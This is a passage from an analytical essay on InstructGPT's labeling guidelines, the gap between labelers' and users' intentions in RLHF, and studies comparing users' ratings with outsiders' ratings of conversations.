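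OpenAI's survey is slight evidence against Coyne's prediction that such instructions would leave labelers unsure whose standard to apply. All 19 respondents agreed, 11 of them strongly, that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But their employer ran the survey and didn't ask whose standard they thought they were applying. Two people can both find an instruction clear and understand it differently. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and their disagreements could reflect different readings of the guidelines or just different tastes.

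### Helpfulness first, then harmlessness

The published guidelines come from the final evaluations, in which contractors judged finished models, not from the labeling used to train the reward model. For training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". The instructions also changed during the project, as the researchers gave feedback, fixed confusing passages and got a better idea of what they wanted to measure. The code repository that OpenAI published with the paper links to guidelines for the final evaluations and for a separate toxicity test, but not to the guidelines for training.

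Suppose a customer asks for a cruel joke about a colleague, and a labeler must choose between a funny, vicious joke and a polite refusal. Under the training priorities, the labeler should generally prefer the joke because it does what the customer asked. The reward model learned from labels made under these priorities, although the same labeler should generally prefer the refusal in the final evaluation.

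Ouyang and colleagues started with helpfulness because teaching a model to refuse would have required them to decide what it should refuse, and a model that learned to refuse too broadly might turn down harmless requests. They left those decisions for later work. In the meantime, the training standard was closer to the customer's wishes than the published guidelines suggest, although OpenAI, not the customer, had decided to put those wishes first.

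In the final evaluations, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of the equally large GPT-3. The change in priorities may have mattered little in most comparisons. Labelers marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and an answer that ignores the request, as GPT-3's often did, is bad under either set of priorities. The overall preference rate is weak evidence about the minority of prompts on which the two sets conflict.

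### Hedging, compliance and an abandoned label

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a plain answer was available. One question was what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The model's answer began with the claim that nobody could predict the result accurately, then listed factors such as the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, and only then said that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspected that the hedging came partly from their guidelines, which told labelers to reward epistemic humility (honesty about the limits of one's knowledge). If labelers tended to favour cautious answers as a result, the reward model could have learned to score caution highly even where the outcome was obvious.

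The researchers didn't test this by training another model without the instruction, and there is another explanation. A labeler can only choose among the answers on the screen, so if the alternative to a hedge is a confident mistake, a careful labeler will choose the hedge regardless of the guidelines. Both explanations can be true. The published excerpt of the guidelines doesn't help separate them, since it contains no instruction to reward humility. It even includes a rule against one kind of hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise rather than call the matter unclear.

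If the researchers were right, the customer who asked about the pumpkin got a worse answer because of a rule unrelated to the customer's intention. The rule was sensible, and the same customer might have been glad of it on a medical question.

The guidelines may also explain why InstructGPT usually did what users told it to, even when this could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first, but a model that is better at following instructions in general will also be better at following bad ones.

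Guidelines can also fail because labelers lack the information to apply them. Early in the project, labelers had to mark whether answers were "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. A toxic paragraph would be harmful if a chatbot sent it to a customer, but useful to someone training a program to detect toxic text. Playground prompts made guessing harder because they came from people trying out a model, often with no finished product for labelers to consider.

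The researchers replaced the old label with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent or sexual content, insulted a protected group, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Labelers could answer the first few from the text alone, but for the last one the researchers supplied the setting. This made labeling easier, but it meant that labelers judged answers against a purpose OpenAI had chosen instead of the customer's actual purpose, which nobody knew. The final guidelines still required some guesswork, because labelers had to consider which of two flawed answers was more likely to harm an end user. If they couldn't tell from the task, they were to mark the answers as tied.

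### When the instructions change

Ouyang and colleagues wanted more research on how different instructions affect labels and the models trained on them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for reward models that judge answers about images, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Three experts, hired at $250 an hour, judged each example. For general questions about images, they marked whether each of two answers was correct and which was better. For mathematics and specialist knowledge, they checked the reasoning behind an answer.

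The experts disagreed a good deal in pilot rounds. Some flagged details that they couldn't determine from the picture, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Over several pilots, the researchers revised the instructions and told the experts to concentrate on major errors and to count major omissions too. For example, "this is a photo of a person" would be an inadequate answer to a request for a long caption. The share of correctness judgments on which all three experts agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For judgments of which answer was better, which allowed ties, the share without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

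The unanimity figures can be converted into agreement between pairs of judges. Three people form three pairs. If all three give the same yes-or-no answer, every pair agrees, and if they split two to one, only one pair does. With u for the share of unanimous judgments,

pairwise agreement = u + (1 − u)/3

This gives 0.74 for the first figure and about 0.83 for the second. Yasunaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the better instructions, which is plausible, but they didn't run a controlled experiment. Experts may also have improved with practice over several pilots.

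A rise in agreement also doesn't mean that the labels are closer to what users want. The experts agreed more partly because the new instructions told them to stop arguing about things like the liquid on the garage floor. This is sensible for a benchmark, since a question without a clear answer makes a bad test item. But someone who photographs their garage floor and asks for help may care only whether that liquid is oil. The rule on omissions may well have brought the labels closer to what users want, because people who ask for a detailed caption presumably want details. Both changes can raise the agreement rate, so a developer can't tell from the rate alone which of them helped users.

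*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a more controlled study, though not of chatbots. Its participants compared behaviour in tasks that require a series of decisions. A learning algorithm has to assume some model of how people arrive at a preference, and the researchers wanted people's choices to fit a particular preference model. In one experiment they trained participants to follow the chosen model, and in another they changed the wording of the question. Rewording moved choices toward the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for particular models in particular settings. The results may not carry over to language models, because their training usually treats an answer as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between these preference models.

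The design of *AIR* (2025) is closer to what InstructGPT's researchers had asked for, except that language models do the judging. It keeps the prompts and answers fixed, varies the method of judging them, and measures how well models perform after training on the resulting preferences. *AIR* recommends having the judge give each answer a single score instead of using pairwise comparisons or detailed guidelines. This is useful for developers who use AI judges, but human labelers may respond to a long rulebook quite differently, by forgetting parts of it or asking the researchers about unusual cases. Measuring how much InstructGPT's guidelines shaped its reward model would require giving comparable groups of contractors the same prompts and answers with different instructions, then training a reward model on each group's rankings. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind for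 a general-purpose assistant.

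## InstructGPT: whom the authors said they had aligned the model with

In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues say they aim to make language models act on users' intentions. They also write that their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". These statements are consistent only if labelers can tell what users want, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that labelers might not be able to.

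Because a prompt's intention can be unclear, the InstructGPT researchers relied on labelers' judgment when evaluating the models and made labelers' preferences their main measure of success. But the labelers hadn't written the prompts, and the researchers acknowledged that what a labeler inferred from the prompt alone could differ from what the user meant. They didn't estimate how often this might have happened, and they couldn't have done so from their data, which included no explanations from users of what their prompts meant.

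Near its end, the InstructGPT paper calls its target "the inferred user intention" and says this was chosen for simplicity. It cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between aligning a model with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. When a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career, the instruction is to list the ideas. The intention may be to dread Mondays less, and it may be in the user's interest to resign. A labeler can read the instruction and guess at the intention, but has almost no evidence of what is in the user's interest.

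### Four influences on the data

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name four influences on the data they used to fine-tune GPT-3. The finished model's behaviour also depends on the training method and on what GPT-3 had already learned from web text, but the list does not cover these.

The labelers come first, because they wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. The researchers add that the labelers' preferences depended on the instructions, on who gave them, and on labeling being a paid job. For example, a labeler who enjoys a rude joke at home may well mark it down at work.

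The researchers count themselves, and by extension OpenAI, as the second influence. They wrote the labeling instructions and answered labelers' questions about unusual cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's announcement also mentions direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. A few researchers can have a large effect this way, because one reply in the chat room may settle a class of cases for everyone who reads it, while a labeler's ranking covers a single prompt.

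Customers influenced the data through their prompts, but they had no say in which outputs were ranked highest. If many customers ask for advertisements, the model gets a lot of practice writing advertisements, and in that sense the training follows what customers consider the API useful for.

The last influence is the way OpenAI chose its customers. For most of the project, it admitted people to the API from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the customer base toward the employees' networks. The researchers acknowledge that these customers don't represent everyone who uses language models, let alone everyone affected by them. OpenAI's announcement also lists the preferences implicit in its API policies as an influence. The company reviewed customers' applications before they went live, so its policies presumably also affected what people tried to build and therefore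 what they typed.

Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have shown that the technique can align a model with a particular group of people for a particular application. They do not claim that researchers, labelers or API customers are the right source of preferences. They also think it is impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once, or one whose compromises everyone would accept.

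It is reasonable to leave open whose preferences ought to count, but whether the labelers read the prompts as customers meant them is a question of fact. The answer would still be unclear even if everyone agreed that customers should decide how the model answers their own prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues were less forthcoming on both questions in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They moved the discussion of the four influences to an appendix, although they still called the matter "extremely important". In the main text, they kept the sentence about labelers and researchers but not the warning that a labeler may misread a user.

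### When the customer and the end user disagree

A customer who types a prompt into the Playground and the end users of that customer's product may want opposite things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to maximize the time people spend on a platform, whether or not they want to stay.

One of their made-up prompts, modelled on requests to the older GPT-3, shows how this could come up in labeling. It sets up a conversation between a friendly AI assistant and a human who says, "I'm feeling kind of down today." Suppose the prompt's writer is developing a companion app that earns money from time spent chatting. One possible reply asks what happened and clearly opens a long conversation. Another offers sympathy and suggests calling a friend. The developer has a commercial reason to prefer the first reply, but a lonely end user might be better off with the second.

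The labeler doesn't know that the app exists. Ouyang and colleagues write that labelers "don't have visibility" into where a prompt or an answer will appear. The ranking therefore reflects the labeler's idea of what a sad person needs, which matches what the developer or the end user wants only by luck. This limits how much a reward model can learn about a customer's commercial aims from such prompts.

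The case is different if the developer writes the aim into the prompt, for example by telling the assistant to keep the person talking. Under the training priorities, which put helpfulness first, a labeler would have had good reason to choose the reply that prolonged the chat, and the labels would reflect the developer's intent against the end user's interests. Under the priorities used in the final evaluations, the same labeler might have chosen the reply that didn't prolong it.

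### Tests on other labelers

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their models had merely learned the quirks of their roughly 40 training labelers. They hired a second set of labelers through the same two vendors and used none of this second group's judgments for training. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

The held-out labelers also liked the resulting model, though OpenAI had not given them a screening test. That makes the result more informative, because the screening had selected training labelers partly for agreement with the researchers and so may also have selected people who would like the model.

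The held-out labelers also agreed with one another more often, on 77.3% ± 1.3% of comparisons, against 72.6% ± 1.5% for the training labelers. This is surprising if one expects screening to make a team more uniform, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The held-out labelers may have agreed more because they only evaluated models, and an InstructGPT answer is often obviously better than a GPT-3 answer. Training labelers also had to rank several answers from similar models. If the two rates come from different mixtures of easy and hard comparisons, they are weak evidence of which group was more uniform. The researchers described both rates as quite high and didn't explain the difference.

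In another test, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgments of four, and had it predict those of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. They ran the whole test with three random seeds to check that the results didn't depend on a single run. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from with 72.4% ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6% ± 0.9%.

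Guessing would be right half the time, so the share of the reward models' advantage over guessing that carried over to new labelers is

(69.6 − 50) / (72.4 − 50) = 0.875

or seven eighths. The 69.6% is also close to the 72.6% rate at which two training labelers agreed. Roughly speaking, the reward model could predict an unfamiliar labeler's choice almost as well as one labeler's choice predicted another's.

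These results are good for the question they address. The main evaluation used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, so it also tested the models on new requests. But no customer judged the answers to their own prompt in any of the tests. Later experiments made that comparison with other systems. In its announcement, OpenAI concluded, with suitable modesty, that the models "haven't solely overfit" to the training labelers. It called for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

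### A misreading that most labelers share

A prompt with two meanings shows what such tests can miss. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts a request as ambiguous if it has more than one valid solution. One of its examples uses the word "seniority", which could refer to someone's age, role or joining date. Suppose 100 customers paste in a staff list and ask the model to sort it by seniority. Answer A sorts it by role, with the directors at the top, and Answer B sorts it by joining date.

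Suppose that 60 of the 100 customers mean joining date and 40 mean role. Of 100 labelers, however, 80 read the prompt as a request to sort by role, perhaps because that is how people use the word where they have worked. Everyone, customer or labeler, prefers the answer that fits their own reading. The best-fitting difference between two scores is the log odds of the labels, so the labelers' choices give

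r_A − r_B = ln(80/20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

and if the customers had judged the answers themselves, their choices would have given

r_B − r_A = ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The reward model trained on the labelers' choices favours A, the answer that most customers didn't want. It does so by a wider margin than a model trained on the customers' choices would have favoured the other answer. If the researchers hire 100 new labelers from the same pool, about 80 will also choose A and confirm the result. Leaving a fifth of the labelers out of training won't reveal the problem either.

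| In the imagined example | Rate |
|---|---|
| Two labelers choose the same answer | 68% |
| The reward model's favourite matches a new labeler's choice | 80% |
| Two customers choose the same answer | 52% |
| A labeler and a customer choose the same answer | 44% |
| The reward model's favourite matches a customer's choice | 40% |

A labeler and a customer agree less often than they would by chance, even though every labeler was careful and tried to infer what the customer wanted. Agreement among customers is also low because each knows exactly what they want and they want different things, not because they are bad judges.

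Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the difference. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This quantity is highest when the policy's odds of giving A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so with a difference of ln 4, the multiplier is 4^50, or about 10^30. Real training stops well before this point, and InstructGPT's full objective had another term that kept the model close to ordinary text. But training still pushes the policy toward A. A policy that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving A almost always, and 60 of the 100 customers would get the wrong list.

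Most of OpenAI's comparisons had only one labeler, so the data would seldom show that a prompt like this had two readings. Ouyang and colleagues suggested collecting several labels per comparison to find out where labelers disagree. If five labelers each had an 80% chance of choosing A, all five would choose it about 33% of the time (0.8^5). In the other two-thirds of cases, at least one would dissent and a researcher could look more closely. But the majority would still favour A 94% of the time. The extra labels would help reveal disagreement without showing which reading the customers had in mind.

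A researcher who saw the disagreement might also not recognize it as a misreading. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts annotators' disagreements by cause, and the causes include an answer's layout, how much expertise it assumes, whether and how it refuses a request, and plain taste. A four-to-one vote for sorting by role could seem to have any of these causes. Errors may not cancel out across a large team, either. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two preference datasets and found that annotators' inconsistencies tended to lean in one direction.

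In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's labels but that the reward model never receives. Here it is the reading that each judge has in mind. They prove that with enough data a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. With only two answers, the majority wins. With more, the result can be odd even if customers do the judging.

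I suggest adding an answer C to the example that provides both lists. The list a customer wanted would be worth 1 to them, both lists together 0.8 because of the clutter, and the wrong list alone 0.

| Answer | Average value to customers | Borda count, customers judging | Borda count, labelers judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sorted by role | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B, sorted by joining date | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
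| C, both lists | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C is best for the customers on average but doesn't come first with either set of judges. The customers' comparisons record that 60 of them prefer B to C, but not that this preference is slight or that B is useless to the other 40. When labelers judge, their comparisons omit the same information and also reflect the misreading, so B falls from first place to last.

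The percentages for labelers and customers are invented, and nobody measured anything like them for InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers do seem to have thought about shared misreadings, because they told labelers in the guidelines not to assume that "football" meant the American game, but such a rule helps only with words the researchers think of.

The same word caused trouble in later systems. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, show GPT-4 and Google's Gemini answering a question about football as if the word could refer to only one sport. They speculate that labeling practice causes this. Labelers judge a reply before seeing how the conversation continues, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a clarifying question that doesn't yet give the user an answer. However, models may also learn such assumptions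 from web text.

### How clear the prompts were

A serious defence of the arrangement is that a disaster like the one with the staff list should be rare if most prompts are clear. OpenAI's labelers marked only 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and, in a separate annotation, 7.9% of the final test prompts as unclear in intent. The annotation questions changed during the project, so the labelers didn't answer all of them for every prompt.

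Customers also determined the subject matter, and their wording often left labelers little freedom. About 26% of the reward model's training prompts contained explicit constraints, and anyone can check whether an answer has the two paragraphs a prompt asked for. The labelers had plenty of practice reading strangers' prompts. They also saw between four and nine answers to each prompt, and an answer based on a different reading might have alerted them to a second meaning.

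Many of InstructGPT's improvements were also ones that any customer would welcome. On tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Anyone can tell, without knowing the customer, that they don't want invented facts in a summary.

The 7.9% figure is the weak point. It may be too low because it counts only the ambiguity that labelers noticed. A labeler who takes "seniority" to mean role, and never thinks of joining dates, will mark the prompt as clear. People can find much more ambiguity when they look for it. Zhang and colleagues drew on a dataset of real Google search questions in which annotators had looked for other readings and identified about 56% of the questions as ambiguous. That is probably too high an estimate for a labeler's ordinary work, because these were short factual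 questions and a person looking for second meanings will find some that no asker had in mind.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, also counted other kinds of missing information. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, allowing more than one label per query.

| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |
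| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |

The ambiguous share is even lower than OpenAI's, which supports the defence with respect to double meanings. But a request with one obvious meaning, like the one for science fiction books, can still leave out what would make an answer good. About 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data asked for open-ended text or brainstorming, so labelers probably had to fill in something about the customer on far more than 7.9% of prompts.

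Malaviya and colleagues then tested whether the missing information affects people's judgments. They had language models write follow-up questions and answers for each query. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Judges compared answers from pairs of models, either with or without seeing such context. With context, human judges agreed with one another about 3 to 5 percentage points more often, and AI judges about 3 to 10 points more often. The context could reverse which of two models judges preferred. Judges who saw it were also less likely to give superficial reasons, such as style.

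This is evidence that judges who aren't given context supply their own, and that doing so can change their verdict. It doesn't show what the people who wrote the queries wanted, because language models made up the context and nobody asked the writers. Lambert still lists as an open question whether preferences collected from professional labelers transfer well to the people who later use a model.

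The defence is therefore strongest where an answer has a fault that anyone would object to, such as an invented fact or an ignored instruction. Such faults were common in the earlier models. The defence is weaker where both answers are competent and the better one depends on who is asking. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, more of the comparisons labelers face will be of this kind.

### Models for particular groups

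Ouyang and colleagues proposed training models that can be conditioned on the preferences of certain groups, or that people can easily fine-tune or prompt to represent different groups, so that groups with different values could use different models. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was studying disagreements between labelers for this purpose. Researchers have since built models of this kind.

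In the simplest version, the reward model receives the user's group along with the prompt and the answer. Suppose that half of the 100 customers with staff lists work for unionized firms, where seniority usually means length of service. Of these 50 customers, 45 want the list sorted by joining date, compared with 15 of the other 50. The rest want it sorted by role. Sorting by role for everyone satisfies 40 customers, and sorting by joining date satisfies 60. A model that sorts by joining date for the unionized firms and by role for the others satisfies 80 customers (45 + 35).

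To learn this, the model needs labels from people who read the prompt as each group does. If the original labelers judge for both groups without knowing who is asking, 80% of them will choose role each time and the group will make no difference. The model must also be given each user's group. Even then, 20 customers get the wrong list because they don't mean what most of their group means.

Differences between groups matter even when nobody misreads anything. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its own customers. Most come from high-income families and would rather see information other than details of the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who can't afford college without it. Ouyang and colleagues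 had a similar worry about averaging labelers' preferences. They suggested that if a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group should perhaps count for more.

They also cautioned that, under their own proposal, a model adopted by one group can still affect everyone else. Somebody also has to decide which groups get a model, how to make sure all groups can be represented, and how people can opt out of a process that may harm them.

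When a request is ambiguous, a developer can sometimes have the model ask users what they mean instead of sorting them into groups. Zhang and colleagues developed a labeling method that rewards this. Each annotator answers the model's clarifying question according to their own reading of the request, sees the model's reply, and then judges whether it gave them what they wanted. The method selects the initial response that works for the most annotators, and ties go to a direct answer so that the model doesn't ask needlessly. With the staff list, a question about role or joining date could satisfy all 100 customers, though it would add one more message.

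Zhang and colleagues tried this on factual questions with three small models. Compared with standard labeling, it added 4 to 5 percentage points to a score for how well the models' answers covered the different answers users expected. However, they simulated the users and gave each one a known answer to look for, information that InstructGPT's labelers lacked.

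## Experiments in which a user and an outsider rate the same conversation

Ouyang and colleagues warned that a labeler might misread what a user wanted, but they had no user ratings to compare with the labelers'. Researchers who study search engines and chatbots have made this comparison by having one person hold a conversation and rate it, then having outsiders read the transcript and rate it too. Where the results allow a simple count, the outsiders' answer differed from the user's in roughly 25% to 40% of cases.

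### A search system played by people

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2024), Chu, Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether outsiders could stand in for users in judging conversational search, where a person finds information by exchanging messages with a system. They thought no existing system was good enough, so 25 people from a university took the system's place, looking things up online and typing replies to 51 users who brought their own questions. In 45 days they produced 1,131 usable conversations in Chinese. After each one, the user rated every reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4, where 3 meant satisfied and 4 highly satisfied.

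Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, then graded conversations in the same way. The researchers asked them to put themselves in the user's place as far as they could. When all three gave a conversation the same overall grade, that grade matched the user's 62% of the time. When only two agreed, the user's grade matched theirs 48% of the time and the third outsider's 37% of the time.

Much of this mismatch comes from people using 3 and 4 differently. When 3 and 4 are treated as one grade, the outsiders' rating matched the user's 91% of the time if all the outsiders agreed and 68% of the time if only two did. The 91% is not corrected for chance. If most users were satisfied, an outsider who always answered "satisfied" would also match them often.

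Chu and colleagues also report that the user's grade matched the median of the outsiders' three grades much less often, at a rate of 33%, or 62% with the top grades merged. The 33% can't be the average over all conversations. Two or three outsiders agreed in at least 85% of them, and even if only two had agreed each time, the user would have matched them in about 41% of all conversations (0.85 × 0.48). The low figures probably describe the conversations that the researchers sent back for revision because the outsiders had disagreed.

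The outsiders reconsidered their grades over several rounds, first alone, then after seeing one another's grades, and finally in a meeting where they discussed the conversations as a whole. Chu and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from −0.13 to 0.40 after two rounds and to 0.96 after the discussion.

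The outsiders' agreement with the users' order of preference hardly changed after discussion. For pairs of conversations that one user had graded differently, the outsiders' original grades matched the user's order in 71% to 77% of cases, depending on how the researchers combined the three opinions. After discussion, the range was 71% to 72%. For single replies, two rounds of revision raised agreement from about 74% to between 75% and 77%. Discussion gave the outsiders a shared reading of the transcripts, but it was no closer to what users preferred. This is a concern for RLHF because a reward model learns from the order of answers, and OpenAI used discussion to settle how labelers should judge difficult cases.

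The user's grade and the outsiders' differed by two points or more in 33 conversations, and the user's was lower in 29 of them. Chu and colleagues looked for the reasons in the users' suggestions for improvement and in the outsiders' notes and recorded discussions. Eight users found the replies too short to be useful and three found them too long. Two complained of slow replies, two of one-sided opinions and two of answers that missed the question. One user each complained of an aggressive tone, outdated information, a muddled presentation and the lack of a clarifying question. The other eight gave no reason. In one of the four conversations that the outsiders graded lower, the user had noticed the same faults as the outsiders but still gave a high grade.

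So when outsiders were badly wrong, they were usually too lenient, and hiring more of them would presumably not correct that.

### Outsiders who judge as if they were the users

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) used replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, whereas people wrote the replies in the Chinese study. 39 crowdworkers held 314 conversations with the models, each about 20 messages long. In half, the worker described an emotional experience and the model played a sympathetic listener. In the rest, the worker asked about an assigned topic such as the piano. Workers then rated from 1 to 5 how much they had liked the conversation, how consistent it was, and how closely the model's style resembled their own. They also rated how empathetic the model was in the emotional conversations and how engaging it was in the factual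 ones.

Three outsiders rated each of 96 conversations on the same questions and were told to judge as if they were the users. The table gives the correlation between the user's rating and the outsiders' average rating. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

| Question | Emotional conversations | Factual conversations |
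|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of style | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy or engagingness | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Only the 0.35 is statistically significant. How much users liked a conversation correlated strongly with how much they felt a shared style in it (0.75 and 0.67), but outsiders could not tell which conversations had given users that feeling.

One worker wrote rather formally about having all the papers ready for a tax return, and the model answered with remarks like "Ah, cutting it close, huh?" The worker rated the similarity of style 2, while the outsiders' ratings averaged 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed the early mismatch and felt a need to adapt, whereas the outsiders noticed that the two styles had converged by the end. In another conversation, a worker who was excited about moving out west gave the lowest possible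 score for liking, while the outsiders' scores averaged 3.67.

The outsiders also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that takes chance into account, was below 0.25 for every question. An average of ratings this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything, so it's worth checking whether noise alone explains the table. If one outsider's rating has a reliability of 0.25, the average of three has a reliability of

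3 × 0.25 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5

and the highest correlation one would expect with the user's rating is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The observed correlations for liking are far below this. But 0.25 is the most favourable value. With a reliability of 0.05 the ceiling would be about 0.37, and noise could account for the whole shortfall in the factual conversations. Some users are also more generous with high scores than others, which lowers the correlation even if an outsider understands each of them perfectly.

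Other work suggests that the problem is common in open-ended conversation. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared users' and outsiders' ratings of social chatbots meant to be empathetic. It reports that the outsiders' ratings did not reflect users' experience well and that the outsiders agreed little with one another. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, studied outsiders' ratings of conversations with recommendation systems and found that ratings of supposedly separate qualities, including the user's satisfaction and trust, largely reflected one overall impression. An outsider asked about the user's trust may be reporting how good the transcript looks. Müller and colleagues therefore doubt that one annotator per conversation is enough, whereas OpenAI had a single labeler judge most of its comparisons.

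### Outsiders who guess for a described person

A written description of the user might help outside raters. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try out models on their own tasks. Of the 51 mostly technical people they surveyed, 82% had done this. In the same study, six graduate students compared pairs of answers to programming problems and chose the one that would better serve a person described in writing, either a novice who wanted detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wanted concise, technical answers. The researchers told the students not to judge correctness.

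Some problems kept their original wording, while for others the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompt to include the described person's circumstances and wishes. On average, two students agreed on the better answer 94.4% of the time for original prompts and 40.0% of the time for personalized ones. The standard deviations across the 15 possible pairs of students were 15 and 43 percentage points, respectively. The 40.0% figure is based on 24 shared judgments. Judging by the published counts, 15 of them came from a single comparison that all six students saw, so a different choice for that comparison could have changed the result a great deal.

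The 94.4% is probably inflated too, because the researchers had removed comparisons with very long answers or too little agreement among AI judges. Itzhak and colleagues consider the personalized result inconclusive. The descriptions were of fictional users, so there was no real user whose choice could show who was right.

The students' later comments are more informative than the percentages. Several admitted to skimming long answers and falling back on rules of thumb. When they didn't share or fully understand a user's wish for, say, a particular kind of complexity analysis, they also found it hard to tell whether an answer satisfied it. The personalized prompts told them more about the user, but they couldn't always use the information. Malaviya and colleagues had found that added context raised agreement among judges by a few points, perhaps because their context, such as a coffee drinker's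 high blood pressure, was simple enough for anyone to apply.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked outsiders for a similar guess about hotel and restaurant bookings. Language models simulated all the users, each with an assigned personality trait such as openness or disagreeableness. For 175 pairs of conversations, two annotators each chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or answered "About the same". They agreed in 47.4% of cases. The kappa was 0.189, which implies that they would have agreed in about 35% of cases by chance. Without the ties, agreement was 65.1% and kappa was 0.304.

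Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found that two people given the same transcript and criteria often attribute different preferences to its user. When the two choose opposite sides, at most one of them can be right. The study can't show how often outsiders misjudge a user, because no real user with the intended personality rated anything. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured presumed satisfaction instead.

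*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared annotators' guesses with survey respondents' recorded answers. The 300 questions, each with two possible answers, came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Three annotators saw a profile of each respondent, with details such as education, location and ethnicity, and guessed the respondent's answer. Their majority vote was right in 190 cases, or 63.3%, while random guessing would have been right in about 150. On the 42 questions where they felt most certain, they were right 71.4% of the time.

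These were opinions on public questions, so the rate may not apply to judgments of a chatbot's answers. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to profiles that leave out the information needed to answer the question. They note that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about that person's favourite drinks.

Even a perfect outsider couldn't match a user's ratings 100% of the time, because people aren't consistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

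Leaving ties aside, one can work out what this would mean for an outsider who always knew which answer the person was more likely to pick. Suppose the person picks the favourite with probability p every time. Two independent choices then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so the outsider would be right 80% of the time. If instead the person has firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and flips a coin in the others, repeat agreement is again 68%, but the outsider is right only 68% of the time. The ceiling therefore lies somewhere between 68% and 80% for comparisons like these. An outsider who matches 70% of a user's choices may have little left to learn about that user.

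### What the outsider lacks

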